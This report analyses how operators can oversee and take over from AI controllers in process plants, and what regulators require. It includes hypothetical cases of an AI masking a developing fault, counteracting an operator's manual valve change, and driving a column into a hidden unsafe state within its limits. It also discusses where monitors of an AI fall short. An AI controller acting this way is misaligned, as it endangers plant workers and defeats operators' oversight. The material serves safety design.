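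Leaving the valve in its last position is safe only while conditions stay the same. If the feed rises an hour later, nothing increases the cooling. A conventional controller can respond, but switching to it can upset the plant. Suppose the AI has opened the cooling valve to 70%, while the conventional controller still has 40% stored as its last output. Unless that controller has been tracking the valve's position, it will start by closing the valve to 40%. Engineers call a changeover without such a jump "bumpless transfer". Bumpless transfer doesn't help if the AI has been masking a fault and the valve is already 99% open, because the conventional controller can then open it only one more percentage point.

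Winther and Fredriksen's monitor makes the switch automatically, without anyone pressing anything. But because it rechecks in every cycle which controller to use, it could return control to the AI as soon as the temperature recovered, and the AI could then repeat its mistake. A plant could avoid this by keeping the AI off until someone has found the cause.

Herrmann (2026) writes about AI at work in general in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. He wants people to be able to intervene for a limited time, after which the AI resumes without anyone having to remember to switch it back on. This suits a car that pauses its automatic parking for pedestrians, but in a chemical plant the fault may still be there when the time runs out.

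Herrmann's options short of switching off are more useful. A user can pause the automation, take over part of the job, or temporarily change a threshold. For example, an operator uneasy about the reactor could lower the AI's temperature ceiling from 85 °C to 82 °C for the rest of the shift. Operators might do this sooner than stop the AI. Some at Yokkaichi phoned about stopping it before doing so. Taking over one of the 13 valves is riskier. The AI has to receive that valve's actual position and stop trying to move it, or it may use the other 12 to counteract the operator's change.

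### Giving people a plant they can take over

An operator who takes over needs to know how much the controller has been compensating. For the fouled reactor, the screen could show that the cooling valve is 70% open, that it is usually 40% open, and that it will be fully open in about 30 hours at the present rate. If the AI spreads the cooling over several valves, the screen should also show how much of the total cooling capacity is left.

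The same information can trigger an early warning. In the previous section, operators with an AI took a median of 14 minutes to respond, and about 28% of responses took longer than the 20 minutes available. A warning ten minutes before the alarm would reduce late responses to about 10%, if operators acted on it. This works only for problems that build up gradually, since a sudden sensor failure may have no detectable signs beforehand.

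The AI or the fallback controller can also put the plant into a steadier state before a person takes over. A distillation column can often run for a while at "total reflux", with no feed entering and all the condensed vapour returning to the column. In this state the column changes slowly and makes no product. Cutting the feed to a reactor may have a similar effect, although material already inside continues to react. Engineers should test the move into this state from bad starting conditions, because that is when operators will need it.

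**Extra instruments** can shorten the time an operator spends working out what is wrong. Suppose the reactor's cooling water flow has doubled from 10 to 20 kilograms a second. The cause might be a dirty cooling surface or a reaction that gives off more heat. Thermometers where the water enters and leaves can distinguish the two, because the heat removed is

heat (kilowatts) = water flow × 4.2 × temperature rise of the water

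At first the cooling water warms by 10 °C and removes 420 kilowatts. Its flow then doubles. If the water now warms by only 5 °C, it still removes 420 kilowatts, so the heat-transfer surface is probably dirty. If it still warms by 10 °C, the reaction is giving off twice as much heat, and the operator should cut the feed. The control system can do this calculation and display the result.

### Does it help to show what the automation is doing?

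The best evidence comes from three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, compared ordinary displays with ones that showed more of what the automation was doing. The table's details come from a review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*.

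| | First and second experiments | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **What was automated** | Individual components, through controllers, interlocks and protections | Procedures across the whole plant |
| **What the new displays added** | Automatic activity next to each component, and spoken and visual messages | Separate screens with the current step, alerts, and past and planned actions |
| **Situation awareness** | No difference in the first, better in the second | No difference |
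| **Mental workload** | Lower | No difference |
| **Response to upsets** | Faster | No clear benefit |
| **Noticing abnormal readings** | Better | Worse |

In the second experiment, operators rated their own awareness higher when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed, though the higher ratings may partly reflect greater confidence. The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a site cannot use them to work out how many minutes a better display would save.

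The third experiment is the closest to an AI running a plant. According to *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), it took place in 2009, and the automation brought the reactor from a cold start to 50% power. Operators supported the automation when systems failed. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that watching both the process and the automation was too much for them, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. That would be a reason to show the AI's activity on the ordinary process screens. But the operators were also new to automation on this scale, and the experiment varied staffing and scenario difficulty too, so the screens may not have been the cause.

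The 2009 study also gives some support to the view that the out-of-the-loop problem is overstated. Jamieson and Skraaning counted 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop and 127 in which they were in it. After plant experts examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. This is only weak reassurance for a plant that has run quietly under AI control for a year, because operators in an experiment have not spent that long watching the same automation.

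Research on other jobs is encouraging but limited. In studies where people judged a computer's proposals, more information generally helped them accept good ones and reject bad ones without adding to their workload. However, only four of the 17 experiments in the review used experts. Van de Merwe's own experiment with 34 ship navigators, summarised in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found effects on awareness and task performance but not on workload.

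Time pressure can undo some of the benefit of showing operators a computer's reasoning. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, people advised by a computer assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions. Their decisions were less accurate when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. Showing them more of the computer's reasoning improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from having less time.

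"Transparency" can also mean opposite things. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) use "seeing-into" transparency for automation whose goals, workings and effects are all visible. They use "seeing-through" transparency for automation that works so smoothly that users don't notice it and seem to act directly on the task. Bye interprets Skraaning and Jamieson's distinction differently, as one between revealing how automation works inside and revealing its purpose and reasons.

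They give a car's electronic stability control as a good example of hidden automation, and MCAS, the flight control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, as a disastrous one. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Faulty sensors triggered it before two fatal crashes. The crew manual did not mention MCAS, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not see or understand. Boeing had wrongly assumed that the software was fail-safe.

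The same test applies to a plant, where engineers can hide automation if nobody will ever have to take over from it. An AI controller that relies on an operator as backup doesn't pass that test. Knowing the controller's goal, which valves it is moving and how close it is to its limits is more useful to the operator, who doesn't need to understand every calculation in a neural network. Skraaning and colleagues suggest a similar approach for opaque systems, a "translucent box" that gives a limited but useful view of what is inside.

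### Adaptive displays and language model assistants

An adaptive display changes what it shows to suit the situation. During the Texas City start-up, one could have shown the flows into and out of the tower side by side. But a display that removed steady readings to reduce clutter might have hidden the level gauge at Buncefield, whose steady reading was the clue that something was wrong.

For her master's thesis on displays built with generative AI, *When Interfaces Adapt*, Öberg (2026) interviewed eight operators and tried out design principles with six designers. She recommends limited, predictable changes that leave the operator in control of the display. This is sensible because operators in a hurry need to find things where they expect them. But the study did not measure whether adaptive displays helped operators run a plant better, so a site would have to test that in a simulator.

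Adaptive automation changes how much of the work the computer does, for example by taking over some tasks when the operator is busy. A review published by the NRC found that it improved performance and helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures, although there was little research available. Adaptive automation also complicates the response times in the previous section, because the operator's job may change just as an upset begins.

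Language model assistants can search procedures and old incident reports much faster than a person. Bye sees few regulatory concerns when engineers use them this way offline. If a site connects the same tool to the control room, he would treat it as part of the control loop. He leaves open whether it should suggest possible causes or give a final diagnosis.

An assistant that suggests causes looks safer if it gives the operator a reading to check for each one. If it suggests fouling, for example, it could point to the cooling valve and the water temperatures. Evidence from other kinds of decision aid suggests that it should also recommend an action. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), extra information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. The advice also has to be short, because someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 38 seconds for a 150-word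 explanation, a sixth of the four minutes available when the AI shuts the reactor's cooling valve at once. These are reasons to test an assistant under time pressure, including with wrong advice, before operators depend on it.

### Regular manual operation

Displays cannot replace the feel for a process that people get from controlling it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant manually for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was not feasible.

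Operators can practice manual control regularly without losing much of the AI's steam saving. Suppose five operators split the year equally into twelve-hour shifts, about 146 each, at a tower like Yokkaichi's, where people used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes. An hour of manual control per shift would give each operator about 580 adjustments a year, compared with 7,000 before the AI. If the AI saves 40% of the steam when it runs all the time, this practice would reduce the saving to about 37%.

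Routine practice mainly preserves operators' skill in moving the valves. It does little to help them diagnose rare faults, because no site should cause a dangerous upset for training. Simulators are better for practising diagnosis, especially if the exercises include an AI that goes wrong without warning. Operators should also practise taking over from the valve positions the AI uses, since these may differ from the ones a person would choose.

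Practice on the live plant also needs safeguards. The site should choose a stable period, keep the trips active, and agree in advance when automatic control will resume. It could record how long each operator takes to steady the plant, and these measurements would help replace the guesses in the previous section.

### Would full automation be safer?

Partial automation can combine the weaknesses of people and machines. The AI takes over the work that would keep operators skilled, but operators are still expected to step in when something goes wrong. If they can't do that reliably, it may be better to use an automatic shutdown instead.

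The column from the first section supports this. Its ordinary control fails dangerously about once every 11 years. If operators miss 28% of these failures, the safety instrumented system has to act about every 40 years. If the site stops relying on operators and installs another automatic trip, independent of the existing one, that fails one time in ten, the existing system has to act only about every 114 years. The new trip also works without operators, who need practice at running the column and may delay a shutdown to save production, as people did at Milford Haven.

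Bye disagrees, arguing that some design assumptions will always turn out to be wrong, so people have to stay in the loop. He cites the 737 MAX crashes as a warning against leaving them out. An automatic trip responds only to conditions that engineers foresaw and an instrument can detect, whereas a person may notice a smell, a strange noise or a flow that makes no sense. Shutdown can also be harmful, because it can disturb connected units and leads to another start-up.

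The crashes also support the case against partial automation, since the pilots were expected to correct a system that nobody had told them about. People can do very badly as a backup when the design doesn't equip them for it. But the crashes don't show that the aircraft would have been safe without pilots.

The case for full automation is stronger for fast, well-understood hazards with reliable instruments. If the reactor's operators have four minutes to act but typically need eight, a site should not count on them at all. People are more valuable for slow problems that no trip covers, such as a gauge that has been sticking for months, because they have time to investigate. One plant can have both kinds of hazard, so the choice has to be made for each hazard. Bye wants designers to settle the human role at the start of a project. Designers would then have to give operators the time, information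 and practice to deal with each hazard left to them.

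## What do regulators require of human oversight in AI-controlled plant?

Designers who rely on an operator to control a hazard may have to justify that choice to a regulator. Most of the law on chemical plants and refineries predates AI controllers and doesn't mention them, but it still applies to them. The EU has rules on human oversight specifically for AI, but they take effect in December 2027 at the earliest and will probably exclude many of the AI controllers in chemical plants.

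### Britain: reduce the risk, by whatever means

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets goals and lets companies choose how to meet them. HSE therefore applies it to AI as it does to any other technology. A company whose AI affects safety at work must assess the risk and reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, courts have taken this to mean that a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

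In the reactor whose AI could shut the cooling valve, keeping the valve at least 30% open cut late responses from about 88% to 1%. If that limit takes a few days of engineering work, a company that left it out would struggle to argue that it was disproportionate. Section 40 of the Act would require the company, if prosecuted, to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

Sites with large quantities of dangerous substances also come under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH). The company must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. If it holds quantities above a higher threshold, it must also send the regulators a safety report showing that it has taken these measures. It must review the report at least every five years, and sooner if it makes a change that could significantly affect the hazards.

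COMAH doesn't mention AI, but it applies to a plant regardless of what controls the valves. If a safety report relies on an operator responding to a high-pressure alarm, the company has to support that claim with evidence, and letting an AI control the valves may undermine that evidence. HSE's guidance on operator response to alarms indicates how strong the evidence should be.

Companies must already meet these duties, but HSE is still working out its advice on how they apply to AI. It plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27, and wants companies eventually to manage AI risk like any other risk. Until the guidance appears, each company has to judge what would convince an inspector that a person can take over from an AI in time.

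### Two nuclear sandboxes

British nuclear sites work under a similar system and must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". ONR has little experience of AI to judge new proposals against, so it has twice used a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a possible use of a technology before anyone seeks permission for it. Both times, participants examined mock safety cases for weaknesses in workshops, without running an AI in a working plant.

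ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes the first exercise, in 2023. One of its two cases used AI to help find defects in plant structures, which human inspectors have about a 90% chance of detecting. The other involved a robot that handles highly radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox. Either a person would steer the robot while the AI prevented collisions, or the AI would work by itself while a person supervised remotely.

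The glovebox is the closer of the two to process control, because a wrong movement could damage the containment before anyone reacted. The group concluded that a person should have to step in only if the AI fails, and that the system should first put itself into a safe state so that the operator has enough time to make an informed decision. Automatic equipment would then prevent the accident, and the operator would handle the recovery. A safe state is harder to achieve in a chemical plant, because a robot arm can stop moving but a reactor goes on producing heat and needs something like automatic emergency cooling.

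The group thought no one could yet quantify the reliability of an AI component. Where a failure would have serious consequences, it advised companies to set the AI's probability of failure to 1. For the reactor, the safety case would assume the AI had already closed the cooling valve and would have to show that the other safeguards could cope.

It also recommended locking the algorithm and controlling any changes to it. A system that keeps learning might be acceptable as an aid with no safety role, but the group thought companies probably could not justify using one in a safety role. Winther and Fredriksen's design, in which the AI may keep learning because a separate system provides safety, could fit that advice.

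Users should begin with "a spirit of distrust" and challenge the AI's output, but the group expected that operators might eventually have to justify overruling it. Operators who expect to be questioned afterwards could hesitate before intervening.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers the second exercise, which ended in March 2026. Both of its cases concerned image analysis, not process control. In one, an AI sorts X-rays of welds into those with unacceptable defects and those it clears. The target is a 90% chance of detecting a defect that needs action, at a 95% confidence level. In the other, an AI judges from video how runny radioactive sludge is, or picks out particular items of waste for sorting. The sorting AI detects about 80% of the items so far, while the present manual process sends none to the wrong place.

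The weld case shows that human checking can be weak even without time pressure. A radiographer looks at every image in which the AI finds an unacceptable defect, but only at a sample of those it clears. If the sample is one image in ten, at least nine in ten of the defects the AI missed will go undetected.

A person can look at a weld picture whenever they are free, so neither case tested whether someone could act before a deadline. However, ONR lists maintaining attention, avoiding fatigue and managing urgent handovers among the difficulties of human oversight. It also wants safety cases to consider how reliance on AI affects people's skills and situation awareness, particularly where someone has to intervene to prevent harm. It doesn't propose a way to measure these effects.

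ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation, though compatibility would depend on the detailed design of each. It also cites research it commissioned, published in April 2026, which found no suitable way yet to assure an AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that AI can be used successfully alongside other technology. When ONR announced the sandbox findings in May 2026, it stressed that they were not a formal regulatory position. The 2023 findings were not a formal position either.

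### What the nuclear regulators agree on

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators accepted in a joint paper that people may be unable to check an AI controller in time. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. In the most demanding category, which combines serious consequences with high autonomy and includes "AI-optimised control and protection algorithms", the regulators write that human checking may be technically possible but not "within a reasonable time limit". Either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage. The regulators also say that no method exists to quantify an AI component's probability of failure, so a company can hardly rely on the AI working properly.

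An AI with no direct safety role can also affect safety. The regulators give the example of an AI that recommends less maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor and puts extra demands on its safety systems.

On human factors, they point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and readily notice when it misbehaves. An AI that gives little information about how it reaches its output doesn't allow this, so operators may distrust it or become complacent. The regulators want developers to consider:

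- how the operator or the AI recognises that a person needs to intervene
- how control passes from the AI to the person
- when and how the AI may have control back.

The regulators suggest alarms for questionable AI performance, and training in how to recognise a failure, take control and later restore the AI. The advice is sensible but includes no response time, and the regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance.

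Follow-up to the joint paper has mostly been about other matters. In October 2024 the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The review found them generally sufficient for AI, with some areas where clarification might help. The NRC's current project with France and Germany is about language processing, which the US part applies to reports of past events at nuclear plants. In its 2026 sandbox, ONR used the joint paper's categories to move towards uses with more autonomy, but did not go as far as an AI that controls a process.

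### Other US rules, and advice from cybersecurity agencies

The main federal safety rule for chemical plants and refineries in the US is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management standard of 1992. It covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. These sites must write procedures for correcting abnormal conditions, give operators refresher training at least every three years and consider human factors when they analyse hazards. They must also assess changes in technology before making them, and installing an AI controller would normally count as such a change. The standard doesn't mention AI or require sites to measure how long their operators take to respond.

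In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and partners in several other countries published voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* warns that operators who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends human oversight and ways for the AI to fail without disrupting critical operations, and advises against letting large language models make safety decisions.

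### Norway: the operator as a barrier

Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, also specifies results more than methods. A company may depart from the standards Havtil refers to if it can show that its alternative is at least as good. The regulations themselves are binding. They require that no single mistake or failed component lead to unacceptable consequences, so companies need independent barriers.

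Havtil commissioned a review of AI from DNV, a Norwegian risk-management company. The review, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), lists human override as one possible barrier against AI mistakes, but gives several reasons why it might not work. An AI that meets conditions outside its training may not set off an alarm, so somebody has to notice from the available information that something is wrong. That person needs enough time to make a good judgement and a deep knowledge of the process, which in most cases matters more than knowing how the AI works. Small deviations are hard to see, which is a problem if the plant also runs close to its limits.

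Markussen and colleagues suggest that the industry look for ways to detect unsafe conditions automatically and independently of the AI. They also point out that keeping control and safety functions separate will make it easier for companies to introduce AI in control software than in safety functions, because the requirements for control software are not especially strict when a safety function is supposed to catch control errors. However, the operator is often the first person expected to catch those errors.

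The review is research, so it creates no duties. It found no standards or guidelines, as of December 2024, specifically for the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry. Havtil's critical audit of alarm systems in 2021 and 2022 is also relevant, because an operator with a poor alarm system is poorly equipped to catch an AI's mistakes.

### The EU: a right to press stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers to design "high-risk" AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to override its output, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Under Article 26, the company using the AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary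 competence, training, authority and support.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 could prove demanding, because a stop button doesn't give operators effective oversight if they have too little time to use it. But the article sets no response time, and a supplier that sells one controller to many plants cannot know how much time each plant allows. The supplier could tell each customer to test its operators' response, since Article 14 lets suppliers specify oversight measures for the user to carry out, but the article doesn't require that particular measure.

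These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Safety components count as high-risk if they are in products, such as pressure equipment, that are covered by EU product law and need a third-party assessment. So do safety components used to run critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI controlling a power station could therefore be high-risk, but chemical works and refineries are not on the infrastructure list.

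In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An AI that can overheat a reactor seems to meet the second test whatever its purpose. A supplier might still argue that an AI installed to save steam is exempt, because the regulation's introductory text says that AI meant solely for optimisation or automation does not have a safety function. Introductory text cannot override the articles of an EU law, but regulators or courts will have to settle the point.

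An AI like the one at Yokkaichi might also fall outside the oversight requirements because a tower that purifies butadiene is not part of the listed infrastructure. Software that runs a whole tower is also not clearly a component of a pressure vessel or any other regulated product.

The July law also postponed the high-risk rules:

| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and other listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
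| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had since published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

For AI in machinery, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, also by August 2028. The amending text, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, requires the Commission to carry over the part of the Act that contains Article 14. It does not list Article 26, so the user's duty to assign a competent person may not carry over.

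If a supplier has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling it without meeting the new rules until the model's design changes significantly. This exemption gives suppliers a reason not to redesign an old controller, even to improve what the operator sees. It could also lead to disputes over whether retraining an AI counts as a significant design change.

Companies that use AI already have one general duty under the Act, which is to support their staff's understanding of AI. The July law weakened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. European sites with large quantities of dangerous substances must also still comply with the Seveso III directive, the EU law behind Britain's COMAH rules, whether or not they use AI.

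### Must a company prove that a person can act in time?

| Source | Status | What it asks about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| British safety law and COMAH | Binding now | Evidence that the operator can respond, if the company relies on this to control the risk |
| Havtil's regulations | Binding now | Independent barriers, of which the operator may be one |
| US process safety standard | Binding since 1992 | Attention to human factors, procedures and training |
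| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk AI | A design that people can oversee effectively, and a competent person assigned to do it |
| Cybersecurity agencies' principles | Voluntary guidance, December 2025 | Human oversight and preserved manual skills |
| Three-regulator paper | Neither requirement nor guidance, 2024 | A planned handover between AI and operator |
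| British nuclear sandboxes | Exploratory findings, 2023 and 2026 | Time for an informed decision after the system has made itself safe (2023) |

In Britain and Norway, a company whose safety argument relies on an operator to stop an accident should be able to show that the operator can act in time. The company has much less to prove about the operator if it instead installs independent trips that control the hazard without human help. This gives companies a good reason to automate the response to fast hazards.

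The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI but is vague about how much time a person must have to intervene. Suppose a power station has a high-risk AI controller and a trained operator on every shift, with the authority and the means to stop it. The operator has four minutes to act but usually needs eight. The company has assigned a competent person, as Article 26 requires, but whether the design satisfies Article 14 depends on how strictly regulators interpret the word "effectively". Under British law, the company could not reasonably count on that operator as a safeguard. A plant with excellent automatic trips and no way for a person to interrupt the AI might satisfy British law but would breach Article 14.

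The NRC's criteria for manual actions during a fire come closest to requiring proof that operators can act in time, because they call for a timed demonstration with time to spare. None of the rules in the table sets an equivalent test for taking over from an AI. A British site is supposed to have evidence for its claims about operators, but it can still use the standard failure rate of one in ten in its risk assessment without having timed anyone. That figure would stand unless an inspector challenged it.

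## What should a safety case show about people and time?

An inspector who challenged that figure would ask where it came from. To answer, a site needs evidence about its own operators, alarms and plant for each hazard it leaves to a person. It also needs a way to tell when that evidence no longer supports the claim.

### HSE's research

HSE's website lists research called "Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Applications", supported by the UK AI Security Institute, which examined how AI and process safety interact at major hazard sites. HSE does not appear to have published a report on it by early December 2026. The website's one-sentence description includes no method, case study or findings on operators, missing alarms or timing.

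The research may be the SAFEHAZ project under another name. The UK AI Security Institute lists Martin Thomson of HSE and Richard Waine of Emlyn Square as SAFEHAZ's leaders, and the funder and subject match, but neither organisation says the two are the same. An earlier HSE page described funding from the institute for a different study, on the feasibility of AI in the supply chain for net-zero technologies.

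One of HSE's scientists has published a method for assessing AI risks, and other researchers have published parts of what a site would need. A hypothetical column can show how the parts fit together.

### Which claims rely on a person?

Suppose a distillation column separates a solvent from a heavy residue. Once a minute, an AI sets three targets: the steam flow to the reboiler, the flow of condensed liquid returned to the top, and the liquid level at the base. Ordinary controllers move the valves. Software outside the AI keeps the steam target between 6 and 12 tonnes an hour and the level target between 40% and 70%. One console operator watches this column and two other units, and a field operator walks round every four hours. A separate trip shuts off the steam if the pressure reaches 3.5 bar. An alarm sounds if the level at the base falls to 35%, but a low level does not set off a trip.

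The site's risk assessment includes a claim that the operator will respond to the high-pressure alarm and so reduce demands on the trip tenfold. Other claims about people are harder to spot because they are only implied, by phrases such as "under operator supervision". An analyst can find them by asking whether each safeguard would still work if the control room were empty. Asking this about the column reveals a second claim, that somebody will notice if anything goes wrong at the base.

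Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands was relying on a claim like this when a reactor exploded during a start-up in 2014. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) writes that managers seemed to count on operators seeing something strange and stopping the process, but did not give them the information and training to do so. The operators expected alarms and swings in pressure during start-up. Their screens did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and the reactor had too few thermometers to detect its hot spots. They thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat.

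A site can also count the same person twice. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, gives the example of a driverless factory vehicle that makes a dangerous navigation error once every ten years. Four safeguards each reduce the risk:

| Safeguard | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| The vehicle detects its own abnormal behaviour | 0.1 |
| An operator overrides it remotely | 0.1 |
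| A second collision-avoidance system | 0.01 |
| A hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 |

Multiplied together, these give one collision in a million years, against a target of one in 100,000. Chambers, who works for HSE but was not stating its policy, notes that fatigue and slow responses could undermine the remote override. Somebody also has to press the button. If the same tired operator is responsible for both, the site can claim only one of the two factors of ten, and the vehicle just meets its target. If the operator can't be relied on at all, the vehicle misses the target by a factor of ten. The site can reasonably claim the second factor only if another person, such as someone on the factory floor, can reach the button in time.

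### How could the AI act wrongly?

In an ordinary HAZOP, the review team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" to each flow, temperature and pressure. "More steam" would lead the team to consider an overheated column, whether an AI or a stuck valve had caused it. Chambers proposes extra guide words that prompt the team to ask what might lead an AI to make the mistake.

| Guide word | Chambers's factory vehicle | The column |
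|---|---|---|
| **Misinterpretation** | Treats a reflective floor as open space | Treats a falsely low temperature reading as a cold column and adds steam |
| **Overconfidence** | Attempts a risky manoeuvre because it overestimates its clearance | Raises production on a day hotter than any in its training data |
| **Drift** | Moves erratically as equipment ages or its surroundings change | Keeps using a steam flow that was safe before the condenser fouled |

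All three mistakes at the column lead to "more steam", so a good team might have found the hazard without the new words. The words help because each cause needs a different safeguard. A second thermometer would catch the misinterpretation but do nothing about the fouled condenser. Chambers calls the worksheets conceptual and did not compare teams with and without the words, so we don't yet know whether the words help people find more hazards.

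Another method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Leveson helped to develop, starts from commands. It treats an accident as a failure to control the plant, which can happen even when no part breaks. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what. In a teaching example from IPA, a Japanese government agency, an operator starts and stops a reactor, and a computer opens and closes its water and catalyst valves. At the column, the AI sets targets for the ordinary controllers, which move the valves, and the operator can overrule the AI. Measurements travel in the opposite direction.

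The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists four ways, and they apply to the operator as well as the AI:

| How a command can be unsafe | AI sets the steam flow | Operator switches off the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Leaves the steam high as the condenser loses capacity | Leaves the AI on because it has always been right |
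| It causes the hazard | Adds steam when the condenser is already full | Hands over to an old controller whose stored target is too high |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Cuts the steam after the pressure has nearly reached the trip | Lowers the steam target first, and the AI raises it again a minute later |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Restores the steam as soon as the pressure dips | Switches the AI back on before anyone has found the fault |

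The last step is to find out why a controller would give each unsafe command. Leveson points out that people and software both act on a model of the plant's state, which can be wrong because feedback is missing, incorrect or late. Asking what each decision depends on and where that information comes from leads the analyst to conditions that nobody measures.

Leveson cites a comparison of HAZOP and STPA at a fertiliser plant. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed the need to shut off a seal gas valve when another part of the plant tripped. That omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire found the problem with fewer than half the people and in less than half the time. This is encouraging, but the researchers compared the methods on an incident that HAZOP had already missed, so HAZOP could not have come out ahead. Leveson also has a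 stake in the result, and says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

STPA can also handle controllers that learn. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied it to three kinds of machine learning, including reinforcement learning, and found that its main steps worked with a few adaptations. But STPA does not give the probability of each scenario. Leveson instead judges risk by how well a plant's controls enforce its safety limits. A site that wants to claim that an operator reduces risk tenfold still needs times and failure rates.

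### What would no instrument show?

The third row of the STPA table involves a pressure rise that everyone can see. The analysis of the level target finds something worse.

The level gauge at the base measures the pressure of the liquid above it and converts this to a height, assuming a fixed density. Suppose the AI finds that a low level lets it change the product's composition faster, so it lowers the level target to 40%. It also raises the steam to 10 tonnes an hour, which drives off more solvent and leaves the liquid at the base 10% denser. On a cool day the condenser can handle the extra vapour, so the pressure stays normal.

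true level = displayed level ÷ relative increase in density = 40% ÷ 1.10 ≈ 36%

The liquid has now fallen below the reboiler's top tubes, which are at the 38% level. Residue dries on the hot, exposed metal and eventually starts to decompose violently. The low-level alarm does not sound because the display still reads 40%. The true level would have to drop to about 32% before the display reached the alarm point of 35%.

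The steam and level targets are both within their limits. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, says that a site relying on such limits must show that every combination of settings within them is safe. Three targets with 11 possible values each give 11³ = 1,331 combinations, which a simulator could run in under five days at five minutes each. But the simulator would reveal the exposed tubes only if it modelled the effect of density on the gauge. If it treated the displayed level as the true one, it would pass every combination.

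### What would the operator notice?

For each scenario, the safety case should name the first thing a real operator would notice and explain why they would recognise it as a problem.

In the pressure scenario, a faulty thermometer makes the AI raise the steam flow to 12 tonnes an hour on a hot afternoon, when the condenser can handle only 9. The pressure starts at 1.0 bar and rises by 0.1 bar a minute, so the high-pressure alarm, set at 1.5 bar, sounds five minutes after the AI's mistake. The alarm is a good cue if it is rare, but if it sounds on every hot afternoon, operators will learn to acknowledge it and wait.

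The tubes become exposed an hour after the AI changes its targets, and no alarm warns of this. The field operator could compare the display with the gauge glass, a window that shows the true level. But if the field operator has just left, nobody will look at the glass for another four hours.

The safety case shouldn't depend on the AI warning the operator when it is unsure, though such a warning may be useful as an extra cue. Adelard distinguishes monitors that check an AI's inputs, its internal state and its outputs, and sees problems with all three. It advises against relying heavily on a monitor to recognise inputs unlike the training data, and against treating an AI's confidence value as a probability. At the column, every input would resemble the training data and the AI's confidence value could be high, because the false level reading is an ordinary 40%.

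### How long would the response take?

A task analysis breaks the response into steps and records what each step needs. For the pressure alarm, an engineer and two experienced operators might estimate these times at a desk:

- **Notice the alarm and open the column's screen:** 1 minute
- **Compare the steam flow, cooling water and pressure:** 2 minutes
- **Decide that the AI is adding too much steam:** 1 minute
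- **Switch the AI off and lower the steam target:** 1 minute
- **Check that the pressure is levelling off:** 1 minute

The steps also show where the design could keep the operator from acting in time. If the steam flow and the pressure are on different screens, the second step will take longer. The operator also has to switch off the AI before lowering the steam, or the AI will raise it again. If operators think they need a manager's permission to stop the AI, as some at Yokkaichi seem to have thought, the procedure should make clear that they do not.

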